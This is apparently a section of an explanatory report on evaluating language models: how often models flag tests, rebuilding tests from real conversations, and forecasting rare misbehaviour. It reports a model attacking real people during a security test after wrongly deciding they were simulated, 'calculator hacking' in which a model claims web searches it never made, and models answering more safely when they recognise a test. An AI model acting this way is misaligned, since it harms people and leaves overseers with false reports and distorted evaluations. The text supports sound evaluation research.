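| 96% | 50% | 0 |

A model that always raises the possibility of a test cannot tell tests from real use. All nine models in the 2025 study guessed "test" more often than was justified. In the study of warnings, the six models voiced awareness of a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

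Such false alarms can be dangerous if a model behaves worse when it believes nothing is real. During one of the institute's security tests in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the situation and found that the model often concluded, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model's stated belief that it is in a test is therefore an unreliable explanation for its bad behaviour.

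### Building tests from real conversations

Developers can reduce the distance by building tests from real usage. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted misbehaviour in the replies. This is equivalent to replacing a synthetic prior with recordings in driving tests.

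GPT-5.2's copies labelled 5.12% of these rebuilt conversations as evaluations, close to the 5.38% for real ones, so the lower bound on total variation falls from about 0.94 to 0.003. That is a large improvement, but a lower bound cannot show that the distance is small. The comparison also used conversations from GPT-5.2's own traffic, so it could not detect changes in what people ask from one release to the next.

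The forecasts are a more direct check. Williams and colleagues predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past and so resemble an adversary's choices. Over several releases, 13 rates that both methods could predict changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 of these and the challenging prompts for 7, about what chance would give. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as its predecessor worked about as well overall as the simulation, because many rates had barely changed.

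The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. The absolute gap is only 0.03 percentage points, so even a tiny total variation penalty would have covered it, but a multiplicative bound would have needed a factor of 21.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the rebuilt environment and the real one, such as in how tools responded. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So for language models too, getting the outcome wrong within a scenario can matter more than getting the mix of scenarios wrong.

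This problem is greatest for agents, whose tools depend on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%. OpenAI still warns that inconsistencies in simulated responses can reveal a test, and that later models may notice what earlier ones missed.

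Outside researchers usually have no access to company logs. When Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI reports that these predictions were worst for technical and agentic misbehaviour, where use has changed most since those conversations were collected.

The method also leaves rare failures largely untested. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of containing such a failure.

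### Extrapolating to rarer failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), from Anthropic, tries to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. It estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to that prompt with the unwanted behaviour. A developer can sometimes measure this chance even if no failure occurs, for example by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text. The largest probability in a sample rises predictably with the number of prompts, so the developer can fit a curve to the highest values and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment. In the paper's experiments, the forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the test contained.

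As a simplified example, suppose that among 10,000 prompts, 100 have an elicitation probability above one in a million, 10 above one in 100,000 and 1 above one in 10,000. A developer who draws one response to each prompt will almost certainly see no failure. But the number of prompts above a given probability falls tenfold each time that probability rises tenfold. If this pattern continues, about one prompt in 10 million has an elicitation probability above 10%, and a service that handles 10 million requests a day would receive about one such prompt a day.

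The forecast holds only if the pattern continues. If the number of prompts instead fell a hundredfold at each step beyond one in 10,000, a prompt this dangerous would appear only once in 10 billion requests. The 10,000 tested prompts fit both possibilities equally well. The paper lists uncertainty estimates and checks on the fit as possible additions. Without them, a forecast cannot serve as a certificate.

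Extrapolation also doesn't reduce the gap between test and deployment. The paper suggests building test sets from earlier usage or small trial releases, in the hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. If the model recognises the test prompts and gives safer answers to them, all the measured probabilities will be too low, and so will the forecast. Updating the forecast with probabilities measured during deployment would reduce this problem, but the developer would have to release the model before having that evidence.
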